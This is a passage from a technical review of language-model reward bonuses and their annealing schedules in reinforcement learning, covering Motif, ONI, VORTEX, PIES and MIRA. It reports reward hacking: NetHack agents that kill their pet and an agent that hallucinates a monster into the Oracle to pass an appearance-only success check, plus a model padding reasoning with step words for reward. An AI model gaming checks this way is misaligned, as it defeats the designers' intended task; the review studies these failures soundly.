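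This norm was weak because the cut-off at the median raised the reward for messages about kicking a kitten to zero, even though they were among the language model's least preferred. The agent was therefore neither rewarded nor penalized for hurting the pet. The 33.4 percent comes from agents trained without the score. Adding the score brings back the points for killing the pet, which a language reward of zero does not offset. Annealing the language reward away would leave the reward under which agents killed their pet 99.4 percent of the time.

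The norm also depended on the prompt. When Klissarov and colleagues asked for agents that engage in combat, the language model's preferences shifted towards the message "Really attack the little dog?", and the agents killed 150 percent more monsters than with a prompt that gave no hints. Prompts are therefore a convenient way to steer behaviour, but changing the wording can also remove a norm that the designer never wrote down.

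### The agent that hallucinated its goal

The strangest result came from the "oracle" task, which gives the agent a reward of 50 for standing next to a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Agents trained on the extrinsic reward alone never succeeded, while those trained on Motif's combined reward succeeded about 30 percent of the time, even though they almost never left the first level.

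The agents had learned to wait, often for thousands of steps, until a yellow mold, a type of monster, appeared. They killed it and ate its corpse, which makes the character hallucinate, so monsters look like other creatures. Then they found another monster and avoided attacking it, even if it attacked them. If they survived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle. The software's test for success was based only on appearance, so they received the reward.

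The extrinsic coefficient in this task was 10, so λ was only 0.01. A success was worth 500, while a message one standard deviation above the mean was worth 0.1 the first time it appeared. One success was therefore worth as much as 5,000 such messages, but the language still determined which solution the agent found. Until the first success, the extrinsic reward is zero whatever its coefficient, so the agent learns only from the language reward, however small. The ratio between the two rewards matters only once the agent has started to succeed, and by then it has already found a particular solution.

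Klissarov and colleagues confirmed how much the language mattered by rewording the prompt. The new version had nearly the same meaning, but it called the descriptions "messages" and asked the language model to comment on its uncertainty. Agents trained with this prompt went down the dungeon and found the real Oracle. The same rewording made no significant difference on the score task, where many kinds of behaviour earn points. The outcome is therefore sensitive to wording, but a comparison of only two prompts can't show which change was responsible or how to choose good wording.

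They named the phenomenon "misalignment by composition", where two rewards each lead to acceptable behaviour alone but to unacceptable behaviour when combined. The description is accurate, but the extrinsic reward contained the loophole from the start. It looked harmless on its own only because agents trained on it never succeeded. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which retells the case and gives the success rate as 40 percent, puts more weight on this explanation. It argues that a stronger search exposes loopholes that weaker methods never reach, so designers should never assume that an environment has none.

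They describe a case from Minecraft that fits this view, though it involved no language bonus. An agent that had first learned to imitate a wide range of human play found a way to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, and collected the reward for crafting. An agent that had imitated only the first few minutes of human games, when players reliably craft simple tools, didn't do this. As with the two NetHack prompts, either solution could earn the reward, and what the agent had learned earlier affected which one it found.

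Annealing would not have solved the problem. Both ways of completing the oracle task earn the same reward of 50, so removing the language reward would give an agent that has learned to hallucinate no incentive to stop. Klissarov and colleagues fixed this by correcting the extrinsic reward in a second version of the task, where success doesn't count while the agent is hallucinating. Motif still solved this version, though less often.

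### What Motif's successors found

In Zheng and colleagues' system, ONI, a language model labels messages as helpful or unhelpful while the agent plays, and a small network learns from the labels. This removes the need to collect a dataset in advance. Motif's dataset came from agents trained on the score, so even on the sparse tasks Motif relied on a second, more frequent reward and a billion extra steps of play. ONI matched Motif on every task except the oracle one, where it still did well. However, Zheng and colleagues used the original version of the oracle task, which they acknowledge agents can solve by unexpected means, so a high success rate doesn't show that agents found the Oracle.

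They also found that the language model's size no longer mattered much. With Llama 2, the 70-billion-parameter model had given clearly better results than the smaller ones, but with Llama 3.1, the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models did about equally well on the score and oracle tasks.

Larger language coefficients helped on sparse tasks, and smaller ones helped on the score task. ONI's main version used 0.4 on sparse tasks and 0.1 on the score task. But Zheng and colleagues also multiplied the extrinsic reward by 10 on sparse tasks and by 0.1 on the score task, so the language reward's weight relative to the extrinsic reward was smaller on sparse tasks (0.04) than on the score task (1).

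Another of their experiments tested prohibitions, a common form of requirement. They trained agents with two opposite goals, to collect gold without killing monsters and to kill monsters without collecting gold. A bonus based on word similarity produced nearly identical agents because the two goals contain almost the same words. Labels from a language model produced agents that behaved differently from each other. A similarity score may be good enough for advice, but it can reward an agent for doing what a requirement prohibits.

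*MaestroMotif* (2024) trains a separate language reward for each of several skills, but all of the prompts require the language model to refuse, "above everything else", to anger the player's god. This norm is explicit, unlike the sparing of the pet, but it is part of the same reward as the advice about the skill, so annealing that reward would remove both.

### A preference that is meant to last

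*VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) starts from a preference that should count permanently, whereas the norm in Motif was a by-product. The main example is a simulated health programme with 800 mothers and enough staff for 400 calls a week. An existing planning program selects whom to call to keep as many mothers as possible in touch with the health service. A manager then adds a preference in ordinary words, such as slightly favouring mothers with low incomes.

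A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, turns the preference into a small bonus or penalty for calling mothers with each characteristic. The planner adds these to its own reward and computes a new plan. The system then adds a written description of how the results changed to the prompt, and the model generates new bonuses. The planner uses the same kind of combined reward as a reinforcement learning agent, although it doesn't learn by trial and error.

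VORTEX is promoted as not requiring users to specify a trade-off weight, but its theory still includes one. If a share w of the objective goes to the programme's utility and 1 − w to the preference, the right bonus is proportional to (1 − w)/w. In practice, the size of the bonuses determines w. The prompt advises the language model to keep the bonuses small, for example between −0.02 and +0.02, and to move the favoured group's share of the calls towards 50 percent. The designers therefore set the scale of the trade-off through the prompt, and the language model chooses the exact bonuses.

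Xiong and Tambe prove that the process converges to a plan that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on the other. The proof assumes that the planner always finds the best plan, that the language model's feedback points, on average, in roughly the right direction, and that the model's reading of the preference corresponds to some value of w. The proof doesn't show that the manager would have chosen that value.

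The experiments show that setting a weight is different from setting a level. With no preference, 22 percent of the calls went to low-income mothers. With a preference for them, 75 percent did, far more than the 50 percent in the prompt. In a run that favoured older mothers, a bonus of 0.02 for them and a penalty of 0.01 for younger ones raised coverage from 47.6 to 53.3 percent and lowered utility by less than 1 percent. In a single feedback message, the system then reported that coverage had reached the target and recommended a larger bonus to reach it.

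### Keep the weight, set a level or fade it out?

A permanent weight keeps the incentive in force when training ends. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to want this. It models an agent whose reward covers only some of the things its user values, in a world with limited resources, and derives the conditions under which optimising that reward indefinitely makes the user's utility arbitrarily low. One remedy in the model is a reward that covers everything the user values. Annealing a requirement to zero instead removes something the user values from the reward. A permanent weight also lets the agent depart from a preference when following it would sacrifice a lot of task reward, which seems to be what "slightly favour" means.

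The objection is that a weight sets how much of one goal is traded for another, but doesn't set the result. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this case for neural networks in general, without testing language bonuses. In one of their examples, training had to remove at least half of a network's parameters, and finding a suitable weight took seven complete training runs. In another, they prove that no weight gives the required result, because the best solution jumps from ignoring the requirement to exceeding it as the weight rises. The agent in the blue room jumps in the same way, from leaving at once to staying forever.

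They also worry about accountability, because a developer who lowers the weight on a safety requirement appears to be doing routine tuning, whereas everyone can see a stated standard drop from 99 to 95 percent.

They recommend a constraint, where the designer sets the required level and training finds the weight. In the simplest version, the weight increases while the agent is below that level and decreases while it is above. Suppose the delivery robot must ring the bell on at least 95 percent of its deliveries. After each round of training, the system adds 0.01 × (0.95 − p) to the weight λ, where p is the fraction of deliveries on which the robot rang. Assume the robot always learns the best policy between rounds. With λ starting at zero, the robot never rings, so λ grows by 0.0095 per round and in the 19th round passes 0.171, the point above which ringing is worthwhile. The robot then rings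 every time, and λ shrinks by 0.0005 per round until ringing is no longer worthwhile. The robot skips the bell for one round, which pushes λ back up, and the cycle repeats. In the long run, it rings in 19 out of 20 rounds, or 95 percent.

The robot meets the requirement only on average, by switching back and forth. Ramirez and colleagues needed a strongly damped update rule to make training settle in their own example with a jump. They also concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve, that a network may satisfy a constraint in training but break it on new data, and that a weight may suit a soft preference better. Xiong and Tambe decided against hard constraints because strict or conflicting ones may be impossible to satisfy together. Language adds another difficulty because someone has to measure compliance. If a language model judges compliance, the agent may learn to pass its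 judgement instead of meeting the requirement, much as the NetHack agent passed a success check based only on appearances.

The argument for annealing is that language models give bad advice, and a bonus that ends at zero can't make that advice part of the final objective. This argument is strong when the extrinsic reward describes the task completely, as when an agent has to reach a given place in a game, but weak when the extrinsic reward has gaps. The pet and the false Oracle are both examples of gaps that nobody noticed until someone examined the agents' behavior.

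Most instructions mix hints with requirements, so a single weight is often unsuitable. In "Go through the kitchen, and don't wake the baby," the first part is a hint and the second is a requirement. If one model scores the whole sentence, the designer must either keep rewarding the hint or stop enforcing the requirement. Scoring the two parts separately would let the designer anneal the hint and keep a weight or a constraint on the requirement.

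## Which schedules are used to fade a bonus, and how do they compare?

Most schedules set the bonus's weight based only on how long training has run. Others lower the weight as the agent makes measurable progress. Fading beats a constant weight in most published comparisons, but no shape of fade consistently works best, and many of the reported differences could come from the total amount of bonus rather than its shape over time.

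### Schedules that follow the clock

Let λ₀ be the highest weight, t the current training step and T the step at which the fade should end. The common schedules are:

- Linear: λ(t) = λ₀ × (1 − t/T)
- Cosine: λ(t) = (λ₀/2) × (1 + cos(πt/T))
- Exponential: λ(t) = λ₀ × e^(−kt/T), where k sets the speed
- Step: λ(t) = λ₀ up to step N, then 0
- Warm-up followed by decay: λ(t) = λ₀ × t/W up to step W, then λ₀ × (T − t)/(T − W)

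The table gives their values for λ₀ = 0.3, with k = 5, a step halfway through the run and a warm-up lasting 40 percent of it.

| Schedule | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.300 | 0.225 | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Cosine | 0.300 | 0.256 | 0.150 | 0.044 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Exponential | 0.300 | 0.086 | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.060 |
| Step | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 | 0.150 |
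| Warm-up, then decay | 0 | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.150 |

The linear, cosine and warm-up schedules reach exactly zero at step T, and the step schedule does so right after step N. Exponential decay never reaches zero unless the designer cuts it off. The remaining weight is usually harmless because it is likely to be below the critical weight. Even in the earlier example with continuous actions, where no positive weight is safe, a weight of 0.002 reduces the reward by only one millionth of a unit.

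The time at which the weight falls below the critical weight matters more. In the blue room with a discount factor of 0.9, the critical weight is 0.09, so at a weight of 0.3 the best policy is to stay in the room forever. Linear decay reaches 0.09 when 1 − t/T = 0.3, 70 percent of the way through the run. Exponential decay reaches it at t/T = ln(0.3/0.09)/5, or about 24 percent. The agent therefore has 30 percent of the run to learn to leave under the linear schedule and 76 percent under the exponential one. Cosine decay falls below 0.09 at 63 percent. With a warm-up, the weight rises past 0.09 at 12 percent and falls back below it at 82 percent.

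If the discount factor is 0.99, the critical weight is only 0.0099. Linear decay drops below it 97 percent of the way through training, which leaves almost no time to learn the task. Cosine decay drops below it at 88 percent because it flattens out near the end, and exponential decay does so at 68 percent.

A simple remedy is to finish the fade early and spend the rest of the run at zero. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) does this with a related kind of help, a teacher model that takes some of the student's turns. The teacher's share of turns falls to zero over the first 80 percent of training and stays there. The default schedule is a cosine curve, chosen to keep guidance strong early on and remove it gently.

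Other designers stop the fade above zero. *PhysEDA* (Yang, 2026) trains agents to place components on computer chips and lowers the bonus weight along a cosine curve to a small floor. The bonus is potential-based, so keeping its weight constant at the floor leaves the best policy unchanged. For a bonus that is not potential-based, the floor has to be below the critical weight, which the designer rarely knows.

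### Schedules that follow the agent's progress

A schedule based only on training time fades the bonus whether or not the agent still needs it. The simplest alternative is to tie the weight λ to the success rate, for example with λ = λ₀ × (1 − p), where p is the fraction of recent episodes that succeeded. LaGEA, the robot system with written critiques, uses a rule of this type. Such a rule requires only a reliable test of success.

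This rule can get stuck when the bonus itself causes the failures. In the blue room, an agent that has learned to stay never succeeds, so p remains 0 and the weight remains 0.3, which makes staying the best policy. Even if the agent succeeds half the time, the weight is 0.15, and staying is still the better choice. The weight falls below 0.09 only when the success rate passes 70 percent. A deadline would fix this, because the weight would then fall whether or not the agent had succeeded.

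Another option is to compare the agent with a teacher. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Then Let Go*, train a small language model on a task and then use it to teach a larger one. They set the weight of the teaching to

λ = max(1 − M_S/M_T, 0)

where M_S is the student's average success rate over its last five updates and M_T is the teacher's average over the last five updates of its own training. If the teacher succeeds 74 percent of the time and the student 37 percent, the weight is 0.5. When the student's average reaches the teacher's, the teaching stops for good, even if the student gets worse later.

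They based the rule on an experiment with eight versions of one student, each at a different skill level. They trained each version for 15 more steps on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, with and without the teacher. When the teacher was 41 percentage points ahead, teaching raised the student's success rate by 14 points. When the teacher was 10 points ahead, teaching raised it by 2. When the student was 10 points ahead, teaching lowered it by 21.

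This method needs a teacher trained on the same task and a score that is comparable for both models. If the student levels off just below the teacher, the weight stays small but never reaches zero. If the teacher is weak, the weight fades before the teacher can help much. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, an untrained student with 14 billion parameters already succeeded twice as often as its trained teacher. With the adaptive rule, the student reached 52.1 percent, about the same as the 51.6 percent without a teacher. Language bonuses usually have no teacher score, so the designer would have to guess a target.

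A third approach learns to weight the bonus according to whether it comes before success. Nguyen and Nguyen train a small network that takes a state and outputs a weight for the curiosity bonus there. After each batch of play, they adjust the network by gradient descent to increase the correlation between the weighted bonus and the discounted extrinsic reward that followed. A penalty pulls the weights towards 1 so that noise doesn't drive them to extremes.

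In two grid worlds with doors, the network learned different weights for different regions, and most had dropped to near the lower limit of 0.1 by the end of training. The limit keeps the weights above zero, although the additional factor of 0.001 makes the remaining bonus very small. The method adapts least when the agent has made little progress. In a large empty room where the agent rarely found the goal, almost every extrinsic return was zero, so the correlation contained no information and the weights stayed near their starting value.

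A correlation can also mislead when there is plenty of reward. Suppose an agent gets a bonus for facing the goal, and it nearly always faces the goal just before reaching it. The correlation and the weight would both be high, even if the bonus didn't help the agent learn.

A more direct method would calculate how a small change in the weight affects extrinsic return after the next policy update, then move the weight in the better direction. This requires differentiating through the update, which takes a lot of computation, and Nguyen and Nguyen chose correlation partly to avoid it. The method would also miss benefits that take more than one update to appear. For example, a bonus that teaches the agent to find a key may raise extrinsic return only thousands of updates later, when the agent opens the door.

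*GIFT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to choose which tokens (words or pieces of words) receive guidance, rather than how strong the guidance is. It trains language models on a reward for correct answers plus a signal from a teacher, which is the same model with access to a reference solution. For each token in an answer, the method compares the directions in which the teacher and the reward push the model's output. Tokens where the two conflict are among the first to lose the teacher's signal. The weight on that signal stays at 1 while the number of tokens that receive it shrinks to zero. When all the attempts at a problem earn the same reward, the reward has no direction to compare, so the method gives the tokens in those attempts a neutral score.

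On mathematics problems, this schedule beat fading the weight on all tokens by 2.87 percentage points and teaching first and using the reward afterwards by 1.59 points. However, the schedules didn't provide the same total amount of teaching. Selecting the tokens at random lowered the average score from 79.0 to 77.2. This is relevant to reward bonuses because applying a bonus at full weight on a random half of steps has the same expected return as applying it at half weight on every step, so any advantage would have to come from choosing the right steps.

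### Annealed bonuses in language-model training

Several systems for training language models to reason use a bonus with a changing weight. Of these, *IRIS* (2026) comes closest to using a language bonus. It trains models on mathematics in English, Hindi and Marathi. A correct answer earns a reward of 2. The model also earns a bonus for reasoning that is similar to a reference solution, as measured by a text encoder. This bonus is worth up to 1, multiplied by a weight that depends on the stage of training, and is meant to stabilise early training.

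*Think Outside the Policy* fades its bonus with the linear schedule 1 − t/T. In its method, In-Context Steered Policy Optimization, the model writes eight answers to each problem by itself and a ninth with a worked example in its prompt. If the ninth answer is correct, it replaces one of the eight and earns the bonus. Its reward is 2 at the start of training and falls to 1, the same as any other correct answer, by the end. A wrong answer never earns the bonus, so the model can't increase its reward by giving up correctness, as it did with the bonus for negative answers.

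The method also worked without the bonus, which had mixed effects. The table gives average scores for mathematics tests and for tests in other subjects. GRPO here means training on correctness alone.

| Model | Tests | GRPO | Worked examples, no bonus | Worked examples, fading bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mathematics | 48.4 | 52.5 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Other subjects | 59.0 | 57.1 | 59.7 |
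| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 63.5 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Other subjects | 72.9 | 74.3 | 75.3 |

The bonus slightly lowered the mathematics scores and raised the scores in other subjects. For each model, almost all of that rise comes from a single test, and the test differs between models, so the effect may not be general. The main experiments also didn't include a constant bonus, so they can't show whether fading it helped.

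GRPO's normalisation complicates any such fade. Suppose all eight answers to an easy problem are correct and one earns a bonus. The bonus then has the same effect at any positive weight, as in the earlier case where all eight were wrong. On problems that the model always solves, a linear fade therefore leaves the bonus at full effect until the weight reaches zero, then removes it abruptly. An exponential fade would never remove the bonus on these problems, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that some versions of GRPO add to the denominator. The fade is gradual only on problems where some answers are right and others are wrong.

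A different method with the same initials, *ICPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), uses a weight that rises and then falls. Its bonus is based on the model's confidence, measured by the probability the model gave to each of its own answers. Less confident answers generally earn more, so that the model learns from correct solutions it would rarely write. The method caps the bonus at half of the answer's main reward before multiplying it by the weight. For answers in the right format, the main reward is 1 if correct and 0.1 if wrong, so the caps are 0.5 and 0.05.

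The bonus weight rises along a cosine curve for the first 40 percent of training, then falls linearly. Wang and colleagues argue that rewarding unlikely answers at the start is premature because an untrained model's unlikely answers are mostly random. Later, the model produces unlikely answers worth learning from. By the end, it has learned most of these, and the rest may be noise.

They compared four schedules on Qwen2.5-7B:

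| Schedule | General reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| Constant weight | 55.4 | 49.5 |
| Linear decay | 56.1 | 50.5 |
| Warm-up, then constant | 56.4 | 50.6 |
| Warm-up, then decay | 57.2 | 51.9 |

If all the schedules had the same peak and the decaying ones ended at zero, linear decay and warm-up followed by decay gave the bonus the same total weight. Their differences of 1.1 points on general reasoning and 1.4 on mathematics would then be evidence that timing matters. But most of the mathematics gain comes from AIME24, a competition with only 30 problems, and the results don't show how much scores vary between training runs. The argument for a warm-up also depends on this particular bonus. A language bonus that helps an agent find its first reward is most useful at the start, when a warm-up makes it weakest.

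Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, tested a schedule that moves from a detailed reward to a strict one. The detailed reward gives partial credit for answers that are numerically close, text to which the model assigns high probability, and reasoning that contains step words and mathematical symbols. The strict reward gives 1 for a correct answer, plus a small amount for the right format. Qwen3-4B trained for 200 steps on school mathematics problems. The schedule used only the detailed reward until step 50, shifted linearly to the strict one by step 150, and used only the strict one after that.

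The strict reward alone gave 40 percent accuracy and the detailed reward alone gave 28 percent. The schedule from detailed to strict and its reverse both gave 33 percent. The paper's abstract credits the mixed schedules with faster and more stable training, but the results don't support fading here. They are also weak evidence against it, because Sahoo used one random seed and 100 test problems. With so few problems, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 7 points. Sahoo also found that the model could raise its detailed reward by adding words such as "first" and "second" without reasoning any better.

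### A comparison of linear, cosine, step and adaptive withdrawal

*Guide, Then Let Go* has the most complete comparison of schedules, but it fades a teacher's training signal, not a reward bonus. For each token the student generates, the signal is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, so training makes the token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does. Each token's signal affects only that token, so the student can't plan ahead to collect more signal the way the agent in the blue room does with its bonus.

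Huang and colleagues trained a student with 7 billion parameters for 150 updates, using a teacher with 1.5 billion. The tasks were ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. All the time-based schedules started with a weight near 1. The table also gives the sum of each schedule's weights over the run, calculated from its formula.

| Schedule | Sum of weights | Average success (%) |
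|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 0 | 54.1 |
| Linear, zero at update 20 | 9.5 | 68.3 |
| Linear, zero at update 40 | 19.5 | 59.6 |
| Linear, zero at update 60 | 29.5 | 63.3 |
| Linear, zero at update 80 | 39.5 | 63.5 |
| Cosine, zero at update 80 | 39.5 | 62.2 |
| Step, zero after update 80 | 80 | 57.2 |
| Constant | 150 | 45.0 |
| Adaptive | Varies with progress | 69.7 |

Every fading schedule did better than no teacher, while a constant teacher did worse. This is strong evidence that a teacher weaker than the student should be removed at some point. The evidence about which fade shape is best is much weaker. The step schedule did worse than linear and cosine decay to update 80, but it also gave twice as much teaching. Linear and cosine decay gave equal amounts and ended at the same time, so comparing them isolates the effect of shape. Linear was 6.5 points better on ALFWorld, cosine was 2.3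 points better on WebShop, and they tied on ScienceWorld.

The adaptive rule had the highest average, but linear decay over 20 updates came within 1.4 points of it. Huang and colleagues found this setting only by trying several. They also tested linear schedules that ended at the update where the adaptive rule had withdrawn the teacher, which was 52 on ALFWorld and 29 on the other two tasks. These schedules averaged 63.9 percent, and Huang and colleagues conclude that both adapting the weight and choosing when to stop matter.

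The conclusion is plausible, but the results look too noisy to establish it. On WebShop, linear decay over 20, 29 and 40 updates gave success rates of 74.0, 65.9 and 75.0 percent. It is hard to see why 29 updates would be so much worse than both 20 and 40. Huang and colleagues trained one model per setting and evaluated it three times, which reduces evaluation noise but doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

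### Does the shape matter, or the total?

Most comparisons change both the shape of the schedule and the total weight summed over training. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) compares four schedules for a teacher's guidance in language-model training. The best one started at 0.002 and fell linearly to zero at step 200. A slower fade that lasted until training ended, at about step 300, did worse, as did a constant weight of 0.002. The paper concludes that the model needs a period of pure reinforcement learning at the end. But the total weight was about 0.2 for the best schedule, 0.3 for the slower fade and 0.6 for the constant weight, so the result could equally mean that less guidance was better.

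The remaining schedule started at 0.02 and also reached zero at step 200. It had the same shape as the best schedule but ten times the weight throughout, and it suppressed the model's reward early in training. Since the two schedules differed only in weight, the weight clearly mattered in this case.

Comparisons from other fields don't favour one shape either. In image classification guided by text, *TextTeacher* (2026) finds that a constant weight and a half-cosine curve both beat linear decay with the same peak. Linear decay provides half as much guidance as the constant weight, so the amount of guidance rather than the shape could again explain the result. *ProtoGuide* (2026) varies the strength of guidance while a model generates graphs, such as maps of the internet or connections in the brain. Its linear and cosine schedules give the same total guidance. Linear was better for infrastructure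 networks, but cosine was better for brain networks, scoring 58.9 percent on a measure of realistic structure compared with 17.8 percent for linear. Constant guidance was the least accurate on internet graphs and the most accurate on brain networks.

Equal totals don't make two schedules equivalent, however. In the blue room with a critical weight of 0.09, all three of these have an average weight of 0.15:

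- A constant weight of 0.15 never falls below the critical weight, so staying in the room is the best policy throughout.
- Linear decay from 0.3 makes leaving the best policy for the last 30 percent of the run.
- A weight of 0.6 for the first quarter, then zero, makes leaving the best policy for the last 75 percent.

The last schedule gives the agent the most time to learn the task without interference, but also the strongest early push towards staying. A fair comparison of schedule shapes would therefore keep the total bonus and the end of the fade fixed, and repeat each training run several times. None of these studies does that for a language bonus.

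## Does fading the bonus to zero guarantee the best policy for the task?

No, fading only guarantees that the agent finishes training on the task's own reward, and it can still settle on a bad policy. Simple agents are guaranteed to learn the best policy if they keep a separate estimate for every action in every state and never stop trying all of them. For agents built on neural networks, the published theorems guarantee much less.

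### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A designer who says that a faded bonus is safe may mean any of these:

- The final reward is the extrinsic reward. This is true as soon as λ reaches zero.
- The learning rule approaches the one the agent would have used without a bonus. This is true if the bonus's contribution to each update shrinks to zero, including any contribution from old bonuses still in the agent's memory.
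- The agent reaches a task optimum. This is true only if the learning rule can find one from wherever the bonus has left the agent.

Users want the best policy for the task, and the other two claims don't imply that they will get it. Suppose the agent in the blue room always picks the action with the highest estimated value. Because of the bonus, its estimate for staying is 3. It has never tried leaving, so its estimate for leaving is still 0. The designer then sets λ to zero. Each further step in the room lowers the estimate for staying by, say, 1 percent, so the estimate approaches 0 but always stays above it, and the agent never leaves. Its reward is purely extrinsic and its learning rule is standard, yet its extrinsic return is 0, the worst possible.

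Bahrpeyma makes the same distinction for potential-based shaping, whose theorems cover the best policies but not the learner's progress towards them.

### When fading does lead to the task optimum

Q-learning is a simple algorithm with a strong guarantee. The agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When it takes a in s, receives a reward r and arrives in s′, it updates the table:

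Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the step size α sets how far the estimate moves. With a fading bonus, r is R_ext + λ(t) · R_lang. In a finite problem with discounting and bounded rewards, the estimates converge to the correct values for the extrinsic reward alone if three conditions hold:

- The weight λ(t) goes to zero.
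- The agent never stops trying every action in every state.
- For each action in each state, the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum. Using α = 1/n for the nth update satisfies this.

Because λ fades to zero, it eventually stays below any small weight, such as 0.001. From then on, the agent is doing ordinary Q-learning with a reward that is off by at most 0.001 times the largest bonus, so its estimates end up close to the correct ones. Its earlier estimates don't matter in the long run because the remaining step sizes still add up to infinity, so later updates can overwrite them. The same argument works for every smaller weight, so the error in the limit is zero. Once the errors are small enough, the action with the highest estimate is a best action.

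The agent that never left the blue room broke the condition about trying every action. Agents commonly meet this condition by taking a random action with a small probability, which is lowered slowly if at all. Step sizes that shrink too fast also break the guarantee. If the step size for the nth update is α = 1/n², the step sizes after the first thousand updates add up to only about 0.001, so what the agent learned from the bonus by then is almost permanent.

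Even when the conditions hold, convergence can be slow. With α = 1/n and a decision that lasts one step, the estimate is the average of the rewards the agent has received for that action. If the agent received a bonus of 0.3 on the first 1,000 tries and no bonus afterwards, its estimate is still 0.03 too high after 10,000 tries and 0.003 too high after 100,000. A constant step size discards old bonuses faster, but if the rewards are random, the estimates never stop fluctuating.

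### How small does the weight have to be?

While λ is still positive, there is a limit to how far it can distort the correct action values. Let B be the largest size of the bonus, positive or negative. On each step, the bonus changes the reward by at most λB, so it changes the return of any policy by at most

λB × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = λB / (1 − γ)

Since this holds for every policy, it also holds for the best return available after each action. The optimal action values for the combined reward are therefore within λB/(1 − γ) of those for the extrinsic reward.

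Whether such an error changes the agent's choice depends on the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. In the worst case, the bonus lowers the value of the best action by the full amount and raises the other by the full amount. The best action is therefore certain to stay on top if

2λB / (1 − γ) < action gap

In the blue room with a discount factor of 0.9, leaving at once is worth 0.81 and staying for one step first is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the action gap is 0.081. With B = 1, the condition becomes 20λ < 0.081, so the bound guarantees the right choice only when λ is below about 0.004. The exact threshold is 0.09, about 22 times higher.

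The bound is so loose because it allows for a bonus that rewards one action forever and penalises the other forever. In the room, leaving has a combined value of 0.81 + λ, and staying one more step has a combined value of 0.729 + 1.9λ. The difference is 0.081 − 0.9λ, so the bonus reduces the advantage of leaving by only 0.9λ, whereas the bound allows for a reduction of 20λ. Using the fact that this bonus is never negative would double the guaranteed weight to about 0.008, which is still far too cautious.

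This makes the bound useful for proving convergence, since λ eventually falls below any positive limit, but poor for planning a schedule. If λ fades linearly from 0.3, a designer who relied on the bound would wait until nearly 99 percent of the run had passed, instead of 70 percent.

### An algorithm that keeps advice out of the task's values

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, propose a method that never adds the advice to the reward. They call it Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, or PIES. The agent keeps two tables:

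- Q estimates the extrinsic return of each action.
- Φ estimates the discounted sum of the bonuses that the advice would give.

The agent updates both with Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning whose update uses the action that the agent actually takes next instead of the best one. The tables meet only when the agent chooses an action. Apart from occasional random moves, it picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ξΦ(s, a), where ξ is the weight of the advice. (In the paper, Φ has the opposite sign and the agent subtracts it, which comes to the same thing.)

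The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode. With C = 50, it is 0.98 in the second episode and 0 from episode 51 onwards. The agent is then an ordinary Sarsa agent whose table has never contained a bonus. Sarsa finds the optimal policy under certain conditions, including continued exploration.

The guarantee requires ξ to reach zero before learning ends, but it doesn't specify how much training must remain. The agent needs some because Sarsa estimates the return of the agent's actual behaviour. If the agent has followed bad advice, Q contains the extrinsic returns of bad behaviour, and the agent may rarely have tried anything else. In the blue room with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent with accurate tables would prefer to stay until ξ fell below 0.09. With C = 100, that would take about 90 episodes, so the agent would prefer to leave the room only in about the last ten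 episodes of a 100-episode run.

Behboudian and colleagues first tested PIES on a grid of four squares, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent still learned the optimal route. With advice that pointed towards the goal, it learned slightly faster than an agent without advice. Good advice also sped up learning on a 20 × 20 grid and on a task of balancing a pole on a cart, but they didn't test bad advice on these larger tasks.

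They also chose C to suit the advice. Out of 5, 10, 20 and 50, the best value on the small grid was 5 for the bad advice and 50 for the good. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose C this way. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) raises this objection, noting that a fixed schedule can waste samples on bad advice and give good advice too little time.

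### What MIRA guarantees for neural networks

*MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) also keeps language out of the reward, but its agent is a neural network guided by a language model. Before training, the language model generates subgoals and short sequences of actions from a description of the task. The system stores these in a graph and adds the agent's own successful sequences during training. If the agent's behaviour matches nothing in the graph for several episodes, the system queries the language model for more suggestions. It discards suggestions for which the language model's confidence is low, or which the model doesn't produce consistently across several queries.

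For each action the agent takes, MIRA calculates a utility U by multiplying four numbers:

- The similarity between the agent's step and a stored step. In the grid worlds, this is 1 if the position, direction and action all match, 0.7 if only the position and action match, 0.4 for a looser match and 0 otherwise.
- The overlap between the stored step's subgoal and the agent's current one.
- The estimated progress that the stored sequence makes towards its subgoal.
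- The system's confidence in the stored sequence.

It then combines the utility with the ordinary advantage A to get a shaped advantage:

Ã = ηA + ξU

Here η, the weight of the advantage, lies between 0 and 1 and rises towards 1 during training. The weight of the guidance, ξ as in PIES, falls towards 0 and cannot exceed δη, where δ is less than 1, so the guidance always has a smaller weight than the advantage. This bound does not limit the sizes of the two terms themselves. As with Motif's language reward, the guidance alone sets the direction of learning until the agent first succeeds, however small ξ is.

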